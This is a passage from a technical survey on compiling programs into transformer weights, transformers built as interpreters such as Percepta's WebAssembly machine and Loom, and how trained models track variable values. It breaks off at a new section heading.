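Tracr first determines which operations depend on which, and lists every value that each variable could take. The list is finite because the programmer fixes the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. Each variable then gets its own directions in the residual stream, at right angles to all the others, so writing to one variable doesn't change the rest. A categorical variable gets one dimension per category, with a 1 in the current category's dimension and 0 in the others. A numerical variable gets a single dimension.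 The example needs 14 dimensions: 12 for the input, one for `is_x` and one for `frac_prevs`.

Feed-forward layers implement elementwise operations on categorical variables as lookup tables. Each hidden unit detects a possible input and adds the matching output to the residual stream. For numerical variables, the layers approximate the function in small steps.

A selector becomes a matrix that combines the query at position i with the key at position j into a score sᵢⱼ, which is 1 if the predicate holds and 0 if it does not. Attention turns scores into weights with the softmax function, and Tracr multiplies the scores by 100 first:

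weight on position j = exp(100 sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100 sᵢₖ)

The selected positions then share the attention equally, and the others get almost none. Giving the beginning-of-sequence token a score of ½ makes it receive attention only when nothing else matches. A second matrix reads the value variable at the selected positions and writes the average into the directions of the output variable. On the input "xacx", the compiled model returns 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

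Lindner and colleagues compiled programs for every task in the RASP paper, though they had to rewrite a few. Their compiler, Tracr, lacks RASP's "and" and "or" operations for joining selectors. They proved that a single head can't generally implement "or" by combining two selectors in the obvious way, because a position that meets both conditions would outscore a position that meets only one. Researchers mainly use the compiled models as test cases for interpretability methods.

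### Loops, rules and rotary positions

Tracr's lookup tables can become very large, because a function of several variables needs an entry for every combination of their values. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the tables with rules that include only the variables that matter and leave the rest unchanged. One ALTA program solves SCAN, a benchmark for translating commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled model's feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 hidden units.

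ALTA also adds loops. RASP has none that depend on the input, since an ordinary transformer has a fixed stack of layers. ALTA gives every layer the same weights, so running one more layer amounts to going round the loop once more. Its programs compile to Universal Transformers, a variant that repeats a layer until some stopping condition holds. One program computes parity, meaning whether a row of bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. Each position starts with its own bit, and only the first position starts out marked as done. The loop contains one instruction: if a position is not done but its left neighbour is, combine the neighbour's parity with its own bit and mark the position as done. For the input 1, 0, 1:

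| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 (done) | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 1 |
| After layer 2 | 1 (done) | 1 (done) | 0 (done) |

The last position ends with 0 because the number of 1s is even. This is much closer to how an interpreter steps through instructions than RASP's addition, which happens all at once.

Training did not find this step-by-step program, though. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers on the correct answers for inputs of up to 20 bits and tested them on 21 to 40 bits. All the variants behaved like a different program, which counts all the 1s in a single layer and then looks up whether that count is odd. They handled some longer inputs but failed when an input had more 1s than any in the training data. Training favoured the counting program, which has fewer layers, even though it needs 31 rules to cover the training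 data and the step-by-step program needs only 7. The step-by-step program did generalise to the longer inputs when they trained the feed-forward layers on its execution traces and compiled the remaining weights.

RASP is better suited to analysing a whole input than to generating text. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) introduces a language for generation, the Production System Language (PSL), based on an old idea from cognitive science called a production system. A production system is a list of rules, each with a condition and an action, that read from and write to a shared workspace. In PSL, every token position has a set of variables. A rule's condition requires some of these to have particular values, and its action fills in others. Each rule takes up one layer, where an attention head tests the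 condition by matching queries with keys and carries out the action by copying information.

Their main task is to apply a pattern after seeing one example. The prompt might pair "the program was translated by a compiler" with "translated (a compiler, the program)", then give "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". One set of rules labels every symbol with the part of the prompt it belongs to and the slot it fills in the pattern. Another set writes the answer, either continuing the current slot or starting the next one. Slightly simplified, the rule for continuing a slot is:

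```
if    previous_symbol[n] == symbol[N]
      and previous_region[n] == new_question
      and n does not start a slot
then  symbol[N] := symbol[n]
      slot[N]   := slot[n]
```

Here N is the position that the rule updates and n is any position that meets the condition. Suppose the answer so far is "chased (a small". The current symbol is "small", and in the new question "small" comes just before "black", so the rule copies "black". The rule also sets a flag that stops the rules for starting a new slot from firing, which lets the programmer write an if-else. The order of the layers serves as a program counter, and the flags determine which rules take effect.

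The program has 24 rules for labelling the prompt and 7 for writing the answer. It compiles to a transformer with all-or-nothing attention and no feed-forward layers, since the task only requires copying symbols. Despite this restriction, PSL can in principle express any computable function if blocks of rules can repeat. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their results concern what a transformer can compute and do not establish what it learns.

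In *A Low-Level Representation for Transformer Computation*, Rousell says that RASP and Tracr put ease of writing ahead of realism. Rousell's own language, TLang, stays closer to the transformer's actual components. Its variables are features, meaning directions in the residual stream, and its two operations are a single attention head and a single feed-forward neuron. For example, a neuron that computes max(0, p + c − 1) outputs 1 only if features p ("the previous token is a name") and c ("the current token is a name") both equal 1.

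TLang also covers rotary position encodings, which most current models use. These rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart their tokens are. The programmer states which features a head should compare and at what distance the match should be strongest. TLang also lets the programmer make features overlap, whereas Tracr always keeps them separate.

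Working at this level exposes details that descriptions in words leave out. One known mechanism in GPT-2 includes a head that looks for earlier copies of the current token and, if it finds one, marks the current token as a duplicate. But every token also matches itself, so a head written this way would mark every token. In Rousell's version, the head attends equally to all matches and to the beginning-of-sequence token, and writes 3 − 6a, where a is the share of attention on the beginning-of-sequence token. With no earlier copy, a is 1/2 and the head writes 0, while with one earlier copy, a is 1/3 and it writes 1.

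### What the operations can and can't compute

Another group of researchers instead cut RASP down until it matched some class of transformers exactly, so that results about the reduced language also hold for those transformers. They study formal languages, which are sets of strings, and ask whether a transformer can tell which strings belong to a given set.

*Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) presents B-RASP, a programming language whose only values are true and false. Each attention operation reads from one position, the leftmost or rightmost that meets a condition. B-RASP programs and transformers with this "hard" attention and no position encodings can be translated into each other. Both recognise exactly the star-free languages, which are the sets of strings that can be built from single symbols using concatenation,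 union and complement. The strings that alternate a and b form a star-free language, but the even-length strings of a's do not, even though a machine with just two states can recognise them. Adding more layers always allows these transformers to recognise more languages.

C-RASP, from Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, adds counting. Its central operation gives the number of positions so far at which some condition holds. To check whether brackets balance, a program counts the opening and closing brackets, notes any position where the closing ones are ahead, and counts those violations. For "())(":

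| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening brackets so far | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Closing brackets so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Violation here? | no | no | yes | no |
| Violations so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The program rejects the string because there has been a violation, even though the totals are equal at the end. Attention that spreads evenly over all the positions so far can do this counting. At position i it yields the count divided by i + 1, and because all the counts at one position have the same divisor, they can still be compared. C-RASP programs compile exactly into transformers that use ordinary soft attention and normalisation (a rescaling step in real models that Tracr omits), and this holds for inputs of any length.

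C-RASP exactly captures the class of transformers that round numbers to a fixed precision everywhere except inside attention. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025) proved that a program with counts nested k deep corresponds to a transformer of this kind with k layers. It also proved that deeper transformers can recognise more languages, using strings of alternating blocks of a's and b's, such as aabbbaab, which has four blocks. The theory predicts that k layers can recognise strings with exactly k + 2 blocks but no more. In experiments, one-layer transformers scored 100% on three blocks and 22% on four, while two-layer transformers scored 100% on four and 51% on five. The prediction held fairly well up to nine layers, but ten-layer transformers reached only 62% on twelve blocks.

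C-RASP is also linked to length generalisation, the ability to handle inputs longer than those in training. An earlier conjecture tied this ability to short programs in another variant, RASP-L. A later proof showed that, under an idealised form of training, transformers generalise to all lengths on exactly the languages that C-RASP can define. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, proved that no algorithm can work out a sufficient length for the training examples from the size of the program, even for programs with only two layers. For transformers that use fixed precision throughout, including inside attention, such a length does exist, but it can grow exponentially with the size of the program.

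### What the idealisation leaves out

Real attention is soft, so it gives every position some weight. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes the unwanted weights tiny, but a programmer can rely on them staying negligible only up to some input length. According to Yang and Chiang, nobody knows whether soft attention can exactly reproduce the all-or-nothing averaging that RASP assumes. Soft attention can also weight the selected positions unequally, which RASP can't do. In other ways, RASP allows more than a real transformer does. Its elementwise operations can be any computable function, and its selectors can use any comparison, while a real head can only multiply queries and keys together.

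Normalisation rescales the vector at each position, which makes it harder to store a number as the length of a vector along some direction. RASP does not model it, and Tracr and ALTA produce transformers without it. C-RASP's compiler stores each value together with its negative, so that normalisation changes only the overall scale.

Trained models also pack more features into the residual stream than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. To imitate this, Lindner and colleagues trained a step that compressed a compiled model's variables into fewer dimensions. The x-counting model still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. It dropped features the task did not require, such as the identity of the other letters, and let some of the rest overlap. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but even this limited training had changed how it carried out the program. Its layers'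 outputs no longer matched the original's closely, and it apparently stored each token's target position as a single number, where the original used a separate dimension for each possible position.

RASP's largest omission is knowledge that no one can write down as rules. Weiss and colleagues do not expect anyone to write a strong language model in RASP, or in any other programming language. Even the small programs above depend on knowledge that programmers put in by hand. In Rousell's version of the GPT-2 mechanism, a feature uses the programmer's list of names to record whether a token is a name, whereas GPT-2 had to learn from text which tokens are names. Language models also produce probabilities for the next token, and many of their parts work by making some tokens slightly more or less likely, which RASP cannot express.

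## Can a transformer be built to run any program it is given?

Each network that Tracr produces runs only one program. An interpreter takes the program as input and uses the same weights for every program. Several researchers have calculated weights that work this way, in networks whose attention heads look up the program's variables.

### A computer laid out as a grid

*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (Giannou, Rajput and colleagues, 2023) describes a transformer that takes in a grid of numbers and outputs another of the same size. A simple loop feeds the output back in as the next input. Each column is one token position. Some columns hold the program, one instruction per column, and others serve as memory for the program's variables. The remaining columns are a scratchpad, where the network copies the data the current instruction uses and keeps the program counter. Each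 forward pass carries out one instruction.

Every column also has a label that spells out its position in binary, with +1 for a 1 and −1 for a 0. In a grid with eight columns, numbered 0 to 7, column 5 (binary 101) has the label (+1, −1, +1). A pointer to a column is simply a copy of its label. To follow a pointer, an attention head multiplies it with each label, entry by entry, and adds up the products. For a pointer to column 5, some of the scores are:

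| Column | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | (−1, +1, −1) | −3 |
| 4 | (+1, −1, −1) | 1 |
| 5 | (+1, −1, +1) | **3** |
| 7 | (+1, +1, +1) | 1 |

The right column always scores highest, because any other label differs from the pointer in at least one entry. Once the designer scales up the scores, as Tracr does, almost all the attention goes to column 5, and the head copies that column's contents into the scratchpad. Dereferencing therefore takes one head in one layer. Writing to memory takes one more, which matches a pointer in the scratchpad with the column that should receive the new value. Labels for 1,024 columns need only ten entries each.

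### A machine that can only subtract

Giannou and colleagues first built a machine with a single instruction, SUBLEQ(x, y, n), which subtracts the number at address x from the number at address y and stores the result at y. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to line n; otherwise, it continues to the next line. Given unlimited memory, this instruction can express any computation.

The assignment `a = b` takes three of these instructions and a spare memory cell, z, that starts at 0. Suppose b is 3 and a still has an old value, 9:

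| Line | Instruction | a | b | z | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | (start) | 9 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | SUBLEQ(a, a, 2) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | SUBLEQ(b, z, 3) | 0 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| 3 | SUBLEQ(z, a, 4) | 3 | 3 | −3 | 4 |

The network has ten layers, and each pass through them carries out one row of this table:

1. One layer fetches the instruction that the program counter points to.
2. One layer, with two heads, fetches the two numbers.
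3. Three layers subtract. Two of them turn the first number into its negative, by flipping its bits and adding 1, and the third adds that to the second number.
4. One layer writes the result to memory.
5. Three layers update the program counter. They set a flag if the result is zero or less, and use it to choose between the jump address and the current line plus one.
6. One layer rounds every entry to the nearest permitted value (−1, 0 or 1).

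Soft attention makes each copy slightly inaccurate, and without rounding these errors would build up over thousands of passes. The rounding in the last layer removes the error completely if every entry is off by less than a half. A program stops by reaching a final instruction that jumps to itself and changes nothing in memory, so further passes leave the grid unchanged.

### More functions, same depth

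Programs made only of subtractions get very long, so Giannou and colleagues generalised the instruction and called the new version FLEQ:

```
mem[c] = f(mem[a], mem[b])
if mem[flag] <= 0 goto p
```

Here f can be any function the designer has built into the network, and the values can be whole matrices. Each function is a small transformer. These blocks sit side by side in the larger network, and each instruction specifies which one to use. The total depth is therefore nine layers plus the depth of the deepest block, however many functions there are. Extra functions make the network wider and add heads.

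A calculator with addition, subtraction, multiplication, inverses, square roots and percentages takes 12 transformer layers. The network approximates inverses and square roots by adding up S-shaped curves, one per head, and the guaranteed accuracy improves with more heads.

A 13-layer transformer can invert a matrix by using a loop in the program instead of more layers. The program starts with a rough guess X for the inverse of A and repeatedly replaces it with X(2I − AX), where I is the identity matrix. With ordinary numbers, a first guess of 0.2 for the inverse of 4 becomes 0.2 × (2 − 0.8) = 0.24, then 0.2496, and soon something very close to 0.25. Each round takes a few instructions, so a more accurate answer requires more passes through the network but no more layers. Another 13-layer transformer trains a small neural network by gradient descent, with the training procedure as its input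 program.

A longer program needs more columns to hold it and usually more passes to run it. But it doesn't need more layers, because every pass repeats the same cycle of fetching an instruction, carrying it out and updating the counter. Without the loop, the network would need new layers for each additional instruction.

Giannou and colleagues' network overwrites its whole input on every pass, whereas a language model generating text can only add a token at the end. If it has written b = 3, it cannot go back and change the 3 to a 7.

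### Memory that only grows

*Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes an interpreter that works within this restriction. Tzamos and others built it at the company Percepta. The network is far smaller than GPT-3, with seven layers and a residual stream of 36 numbers. Each layer has 18 attention heads, and each key and query is only two numbers long.

The network interprets WebAssembly, a low-level instruction set that compilers can produce from C and C++. The prompt holds the program, and the network then generates an execution trace token by token. WebAssembly keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to and remove from at the top. To add 3 and 5, the network generates roughly this:

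| Instruction | Tokens in the trace | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| constant 3 | 03 00 00 00, commit (+1) | 3 |
| constant 5 | 05 00 00 00, commit (+1) | 3, 5 |
| add | 08 00 00 00, commit (−1) | 8 |
| output | out (08) | |

Each number takes four tokens, one per byte, and the "commit" token records how the height of the stack has changed. No instruction takes more than five tokens.

Tzamos compares the trace to a notebook in which each step goes on a new line and earlier lines never change. If a program sets x to 3 and later to 7, both entries stay in the notebook. To read x, an attention head must find the most recent entry for x's address. The variable therefore exists only as a rule for searching the trace, with no slot set aside to hold its current value.

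### Finding an address with two numbers

Giannou and colleagues' binary labels get longer as the memory grows. Percepta's heads get by with two numbers for any address. An entry for address j has the key (2j, −j²), and a head that wants address i uses the query (i, 1). The score is

(i, 1) · (2j, −j²) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²

which is largest when j equals i. For address 3:

| Address j | Key | Score for i = 3 |
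|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, −1) | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 2 | (4, −4) | 12 − 4 = 8 |
| 3 | (6, −9) | 18 − 9 = **9** |
| 4 | (8, −16) | 24 − 16 = 8 |

Without the −j² term, the highest address would always get the highest score. The right address scores exactly 1 more than its neighbours, however large the numbers get. But 32-bit floating-point numbers start to round away differences of 1 once addresses reach a few thousand, so larger memories need more precise arithmetic.

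The formula also gives old and new entries for address 3 the same score. A head that averages ties would return the average of every value the variable has had, as happens in RASP when a program assigns the same name twice. The search therefore needs a tie-break that favours later entries, such as a small bonus that grows with time but always stays below 1. In AbdelStark's *Transformer VM*, a third-party Rust version of the design, each address has its own history of (step, value) pairs, and the query (1, 0) selects the pair with the highest step number.

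The interpreter also has to keep track of the stack's height and which instruction comes next. Both are running totals, which attention can compute much as it counts in C-RASP. A head with identical keys averages all the entries, and multiplying that average by the number of entries gives their sum. In the example above, the changes in height are +1, +1 and −1. Their average is 1/3, and 3 × 1/3 = 1, the height of a stack that holds only the 8.

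The program counter works the same way. An ordinary instruction adds 1 to it, and a jump from line 9 back to line 4 adds −5. Other heads then use the totals as addresses. When the stack has height 2, an add instruction reads the values at heights 2 and 1, say 5 and 3, and writes their sum, 8, at height 1.

### Why the search is fast

Ordinary attention compares the query with every earlier key, so the millionth token of a trace takes about a million comparisons in every head, and the total work grows with the square of the trace's length. Keys made of only two numbers allow a faster search. Each key is a point on a plane, each query is a direction, and the best match is the point farthest in that direction. This point is always on the convex hull, the outline a rubber band would form around all the points. Along the outline the score rises to one peak and then falls, so a search can rule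 out about half the remaining points at each step and find the best match among a million points in about 20 steps.

Percepta's software updates the outline as the trace grows. Tzamos reports more than 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. The interpreter also ran a compiled Sudoku solver on a famously hard puzzle by Arto Inkala in under three minutes. The network needs no skill at Sudoku, because the answer has to be right if the solver is correct and the network executes it exactly.

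The fast search restricts attention to the single best match, whereas the PyTorch code Tzamos prints uses ordinary softmax attention, which gives every key some weight. Tzamos proposes approximating softmax by retrieving the few best-matching keys and mixing only those. The search can be extended to keys of three numbers but quickly becomes less efficient with larger ones, and Percepta was still exploring how well large models learn with such small heads.

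### Where Percepta's weights came from

Percepta's March post is ambiguous about whether the interpreter was trained or calculated. It says that Percepta implemented the interpreter in the weights and mentions "compilation machinery" for generating them, but it also says that "the model learns an interpreter". The project page of Turkcan's later system, *Loom*, lists the origin of Percepta's weights as "Constructed or trained, unspecified". Percepta's blog, *Field Notes* (2026), advertises "arbitrary C programs for millions of steps" but does not settle the question.

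Percepta almost certainly constructed the interpreter's weights rather than training them, so "learns" was a loose choice of word. By 25 March, the company had published a repository called transformer-vm under an open licence, with the description "Compile programs directly into transformer weights". An outside port, *mlx-transformer-vm*, lists the original's parts, including a graph of the computations that the WebAssembly machine needs, a scheduler, and a module for "analytical weight construction", which means calculating the weights. Percepta later published another post, *Constructing an LLM-Computer*. An automatic summary, PulseAugur's *Percepta Research builds LLM-Computer by converting programs to transformer weights*, says the post is about turning traditional programs into weights.

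Other people had rebuilt the design before they could see any code. The most informative account, *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?* (austegard.com), describes how an AI system working for a software architect wrote a version from the blog post alone in about a day and a half. This version has the same width and head size as Percepta's. It has 12 instructions and 964 calculated parameters, and uses only 5 of the 18 available heads. It ran programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication by repeated addition and a few other tasks, and its traces matched those of an ordinary interpreter token for token on every test program.

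The same account reports a 35-fold speed-up from the fast search at 50,000 entries, but describes the references to convex hulls as slightly misleading. The keys (2j, −j²) all lie on a parabola, so every key is on the hull and computing the hull eliminates none of them. The search is fast because the scores have a single peak. The project has since grown, and its repository, *llm as computer*, now describes 55 instructions modelled on part of WebAssembly and a run of 1.2 million steps in 0.56 seconds in Python.

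AbdelStark's version runs each program in lockstep with an ordinary interpreter and can stop when the two first differ. These projects confirm that the lookups, the totals and the calculated weights can be combined into a working computer. But they use their own smaller instruction sets, so they don't test Percepta's full WebAssembly machine or its speed.

*WASM Interpreter Transformer*, an outside version, does less inside the network than you would expect from its name. It computes the height of the stack with a summing head, as Percepta does. But it also relies on position encodings that a separate analysis prepares for each program, and these already record where each local variable's value comes from. Much of the dereferencing for local variables is therefore done before the transformer starts.

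### Loom: a fixed grid with more instructions

A month after Percepta's post, *Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) returned to Giannou and colleagues' design, in which the network overwrites a grid on every pass. Loom has 22 types of instruction and eight layers, two layers fewer than the machine that could only subtract. Its standard grid has 1,024 columns: 32 for the scratchpad, 64 for memory cells of 8 bits each, and 928 for the program's instructions.

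| Layer | Job |
|---|---|
| 1 | Fetch the instruction at the program counter |
| 2 | Fetch its values and prepare them |
| 3 | Follow a pointer, if the instruction needs it |
| 4 | Subtract |
| 5 | Write the result to memory |
| 6 | Test the jump condition and add 1 to the counter |
| 7 | Choose the next line |
| 8 | Round memory and the counter to ±1 |

All 22 instructions share the subtraction in layer 4. To add c to b, layer 2 prepares −c, and layer 4 computes b − (−c). To copy c, layer 4 computes c − 0. For a logical operation such as "and", layer 2 works out the answer, and layer 4 subtracts 0 from it. A new instruction therefore mainly needs more units in layer 2.

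Turkcan also reduced subtraction from three layers to one. For any whole number t, the difference max(0, t + 1) − max(0, t) is 0 if t is negative and 1 otherwise. Two simple units can therefore test exactly whether t is negative, and three such tests are enough to determine each bit of the result. Turkcan proved that the method is correct and ran it on all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers.

Two of the instructions, LOAD and STORE, use one variable as the address of another, as a program does when it reads or changes entry k of a list. LOAD reads entry k. Layer 2 turns the value of k into a column label, and a head in layer 3 fetches that column. STORE writes to entry k by replacing the address that layer 5 was about to use. Without STORE, the compiler has to generate a separate branch for every entry that k might refer to, which takes about 400 instructions per write for the 81 squares of a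 Sudoku grid. Adding STORE shrank the whole solver from 1,085 instructions to 284.

Another instruction, FIND, searches memory for a value and returns its address. It works only if the value occurs once. If there are two matches, the attention head averages their binary labels, and the result is not a valid address.

A compiler translates a subset of C, including loops, conditionals and fixed-size arrays, into these instructions. Loom passed all 111 of Turkcan's tests, 50 of them compiled C programs, and its results matched those of an ordinary interpreter for the same instructions. Some of the demonstrations run on the ordinary interpreter because it is faster. Turkcan notes on the project page that this interpreter runs the enemies in a playable level of the game Doom, so the Doom demonstration is not evidence about the transformer.

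| | Giannou and colleagues (SUBLEQ) | Percepta | Loom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Instruction set | 1 instruction | WebAssembly | 22 instructions |
| Program | Columns of the grid | Tokens in the prompt | Columns of the grid |
| Variables | Memory columns | Latest entries in the trace | Memory columns |
| One forward pass | One instruction | One token | One instruction |
| Cost of a step as the run goes on | Constant | Grows logarithmically | Constant |

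Neither Loom's weights nor those of Percepta's interpreter depend on the program, although Turkcan presents this as a difference between them. The two systems differ in their memory. Loom's memory stays the same size however long a program runs, but the standard version has room for only 64 small numbers. Percepta's trace is limited only by the computer's storage, but it grows with every step, even if the program uses only one variable.

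Both designs are slow compared with ordinary software. Loom takes about 10 milliseconds per instruction on a fast graphics card, so one move in its version of the game Snake, which needs about 84 instructions, would take about 0.8 seconds. Percepta's design generates 30,000 tokens a second and uses at most five tokens per instruction, so it runs at least 6,000 instructions a second.

### What writing out every step costs

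Percepta's machine has words of a fixed size, and its speed depends on one piece of software. Two theoretical papers from 2026 address the more general question of how many tokens a transformer needs to imitate an ordinary computer. They compare transformers with the word RAM, the idealised computer for which most textbook algorithms are written. It can read or write any memory cell in one step, and each cell holds a word just long enough to contain an address, which is about log n bits for a problem of size n.

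Earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything had them imitate Turing machines, which are slowed by having to move along a tape to reach each value. Sorting n items takes about n log n steps on a word RAM but can take up to n² log n on a Turing machine. For a million items, ignoring constant factors, that is 20 million steps versus 20 trillion.

*Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that does not use a tape. It writes every change to memory into its trace as an address and a value, both in binary. To read a cell, it uses one attention step to find the latest entry with the right address and another to fetch the value next to it. The program counter is also a memory cell, and the transformer reads it the same way. Each instruction takes about log n tokens, or log² n if the program uses multiplication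 or division. Sorting the million items would take some hundreds of millions of tokens.

No transformer that writes its steps in ordinary tokens can do much better, because the number of tokens needed to write down a number grows at least in proportion to its digits. This also applies to Percepta's machine, but its numbers always have 32 bits, so each one takes four tokens.

The basic construction in these proofs needs a transformer that gets wider as the problem grows, roughly with log² n, because it stores each bit of an address separately. Li and colleagues also proved the result for a fixed width, but only by changing the architecture. One version passes vectors as well as tokens from step to step, and the other adds a recurrent layer, which many recent models have. They leave open whether a standard transformer of fixed width can do the same.

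The theorem also requires a separate transformer for each program, with the program's lines stored in the feed-forward weights. That alone would make the construction a compiler like Tracr. But an interpreter is itself a program that a word RAM can run, so compiling one into the weights gives a single transformer that runs any program given in its input.

In *Latest Exact Match Attention*, Brösamle (2026) proved a result in both directions for a type of attention designed to behave like memory. Keys and queries consist only of +1s and −1s. A head returns the value from the latest entry whose key matches the query exactly, or zero if there is none. Software can then store each head's keys and values in a dictionary, like the one Schuurmans attached to a model from outside. Each new token takes one lookup and one insertion per head, and a new value under an old key replaces the old value. The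 memory therefore grows with the number of different addresses in use rather than the length of the trace, which removes the main drawback of Percepta's notebook.

With this attention, a transformer can imitate a word RAM using an amount of computation per step proportional to the length of a word. A word RAM can also run the transformer, using an amount of computation per token that does not depend on how much text came before. This second simulation's efficiency sets the design apart. With the kind of attention in Li and colleagues' basic construction, the word RAM would have to find the closest key among all the earlier ones, and nobody knows an exact method that is comparably fast.

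### Building a mechanism and finding it by training

These constructions show that a transformer can be built to run any program that fits within its limits. A few attention heads can serve as storage slots and a program counter, and seven narrow layers are enough for an interpreter of compiled C code. The designer also knows what every weight is for, and so can prove that the construction works on every input within those limits, a certainty that tests of trained models cannot give.

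For the same reason, the weights look nothing like trained ones. In the standard version of Loom, 99.9% of them are zero, and the others take only 27 different values. The addresses are in exactly the format the heads need, and the attention is as close to all-or-nothing as the designer can make it. Ordinary training doesn't specifically favor any of these properties.

The austegard.com project tried both routes. Before it calculated the weights, it spent five of its 13 phases trying to train a transformer on the same kind of execution traces. The trained network learned to fetch both numbers from the stack perfectly but could not reliably add them, and its best version got 39 of 50 traces completely right. When the project calculated the weights instead, the network worked at once, so the architecture had not been the obstacle. The experiment was small and ran without a graphics card, and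 a bigger one might well have succeeded. Still, it shows that training does not always easily find a solution, even in a network known to be large enough for one.

Brösamle also trained models, using a softer form of the attention that gradually hardened into exact matching. Small models learned to store and recall many associations. Among language models with up to 834 million parameters, the larger ones predicted text only about as well as ordinary transformers slightly more than half their size, and they were clearly worse at finding a detail in a long text. Brösamle regards the training method as a first attempt. The results suggest that training can make use of exact lookups when the architecture imposes them, but they are not evidence that an ordinary language model develops such lookups on its own.

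In *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, Poggio and Buchet (2026) use this kind of mathematics to dispute the claim that language models only stitch together likely phrases. They argue that the transformer is a fully capable programmable computer. This is true of the architecture, but the claim they dispute is about trained models, and layers that can hold a WebAssembly interpreter can also hold a shortcut.

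## How do models keep track of which value belongs to which name?

Training can produce both a lookup procedure and a shortcut in the same network. Wu and colleagues saw this as a small transformer learned to evaluate short programs, and they could follow a single value from line to line inside it. Models trained on ordinary text are harder to trace, but researchers have found several ways in which they link names to values, some quite unlike a computer's memory.

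### A network that learns to follow variables

Each of Wu and colleagues' programs has 16 assignments, followed by a query that names one variable. The right-hand side of an assignment is either a digit or a variable from an earlier line. A shorter program of the same kind would be:

```
b = 8
d = 2
q = b
e = d
z = q
f = e
#z:
```

To answer the query, the model has to follow z to q, q to b, and b to 8, a chain of three assignments. The lines that assign d, e and f form a distractor chain of the same length. In early experiments with simpler programs, models could use shortcuts such as picking the number at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues therefore generated programs with several long chains and ensured that chains of one, two, three and four assignments led to the answer equally often.

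They generated 500,000 programs and kept 49,000 of them for testing. The transformer had 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, and it had never seen any other text. It learned in three phases:

| Training steps | Test accuracy | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | About 12% | Outputs a digit, with no system for choosing which |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Favours the digit on line 1 or line 2 |
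| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, rising above 99.9% | Follows the chain |

The second-phase shortcut works so often because long chains tend to start near the top of a program. At that stage the model got over 90% of programs right when the answer was on line 1, and about 65% when it was on line 2. Five more training runs from different random starting points went through the same three phases. When Wu and colleagues left a tenth of the variable-and-digit combinations out of the training data, a new model handled them just as well as the others, so memorisation doesn't explain the final accuracy.

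To see how the final model works, they used interchange interventions. They changed the digit at the start of the chain, say from 8 to 5, and copied the resulting internal state into the original run, one layer and one token position at a time. Wherever the copy made the model answer 5, the value was passing through that position. For a chain like the one above, the value takes this route:

1. It stays at the 8 in `b = 8` until about layer 6.
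2. Heads in layers 6 and 7 copy it to the b in `q = b`.
3. Heads in layers 7 to 9 copy it to the q in `z = q` and then to the z in the query, where it arrives by layer 10.
4. Three heads in layer 11 copy it to the final colon, and the model outputs 8.

One head in layer 8 takes part in two successive moves, which suggests that the network represents different links of the chain similarly.

In a transformer of this kind, information flows only forwards through the text, so the state at `z = q` cannot depend on the query. The network must have computed the value of z regardless of which variable is queried, and it presumably does the same for f. In this respect it works like an ordinary interpreter, which copies the value at the assignment.

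At the right-hand side of each assignment, the network stores the value and the variable's name in separate parts of the residual stream. Wu and colleagues reduced the residual stream to 256 dimensions and found 10 that identified the value, a digit, and 26 that identified the variable. Swapping only the digit dimensions gave the predicted answer 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name dimensions gave it 87.08% of the time. A later attention head can therefore match the name and copy the value, which is why Wu and colleagues call the residual stream an addressable memory.

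The model doesn't seem to keep a full table of its variables in any one place. Probes at the end of each line recovered only 30.87% of the assigned values, and the complete state of the program only 8.90% of the time. The model may still keep track of the values, since each could be stored at its own line, much as in Percepta's notebook.

On chains of four assignments, swaps at single positions traced the value only as far as the second assignment, although the model still answered correctly. The model also handled chains of up to 13 assignments, which is more than its number of layers, so it can't always follow one link per layer. It might first join neighbouring links and then follow the longer links that result, but the experiments don't show whether it does.

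### The shortcut that survives

The fully trained model still uses its old shortcut for line 1. When the answer is on that line and the chain has at least two assignments, the digit goes straight to the final colon in layer 1. Swapping the state at the colon in layer 2 still changed the answer in over 80% of these programs. According to Wu and colleagues, the model built its general procedure on top of the shortcut and overrides the shortcut only when necessary.

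On the ordinary test programs, both routes lead to the right digit, so this makes no visible difference until the programs change length. Wu and colleagues tested the model on programs of 2 to 25 lines. Accuracy stayed high throughout when the answer was on line 2 or later, but when it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. Similarly, the success with 13 assignments was limited to programs whose answer was not on the first two lines.

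So the claim of a systematic mechanism holds for only one part of the network. An interpreter applies the same rule to `b = 8` wherever it occurs, but this model doesn't. The difference isn't visible in the model's 99.9% accuracy, and it wouldn't be visible in an intervention study that averaged over all programs. To isolate the general procedure, Wu and colleagues had to set aside the programs that the shortcut could solve. The same caution applies to larger models, whose training data allows far more shortcuts.

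### Labels that tie pairs together

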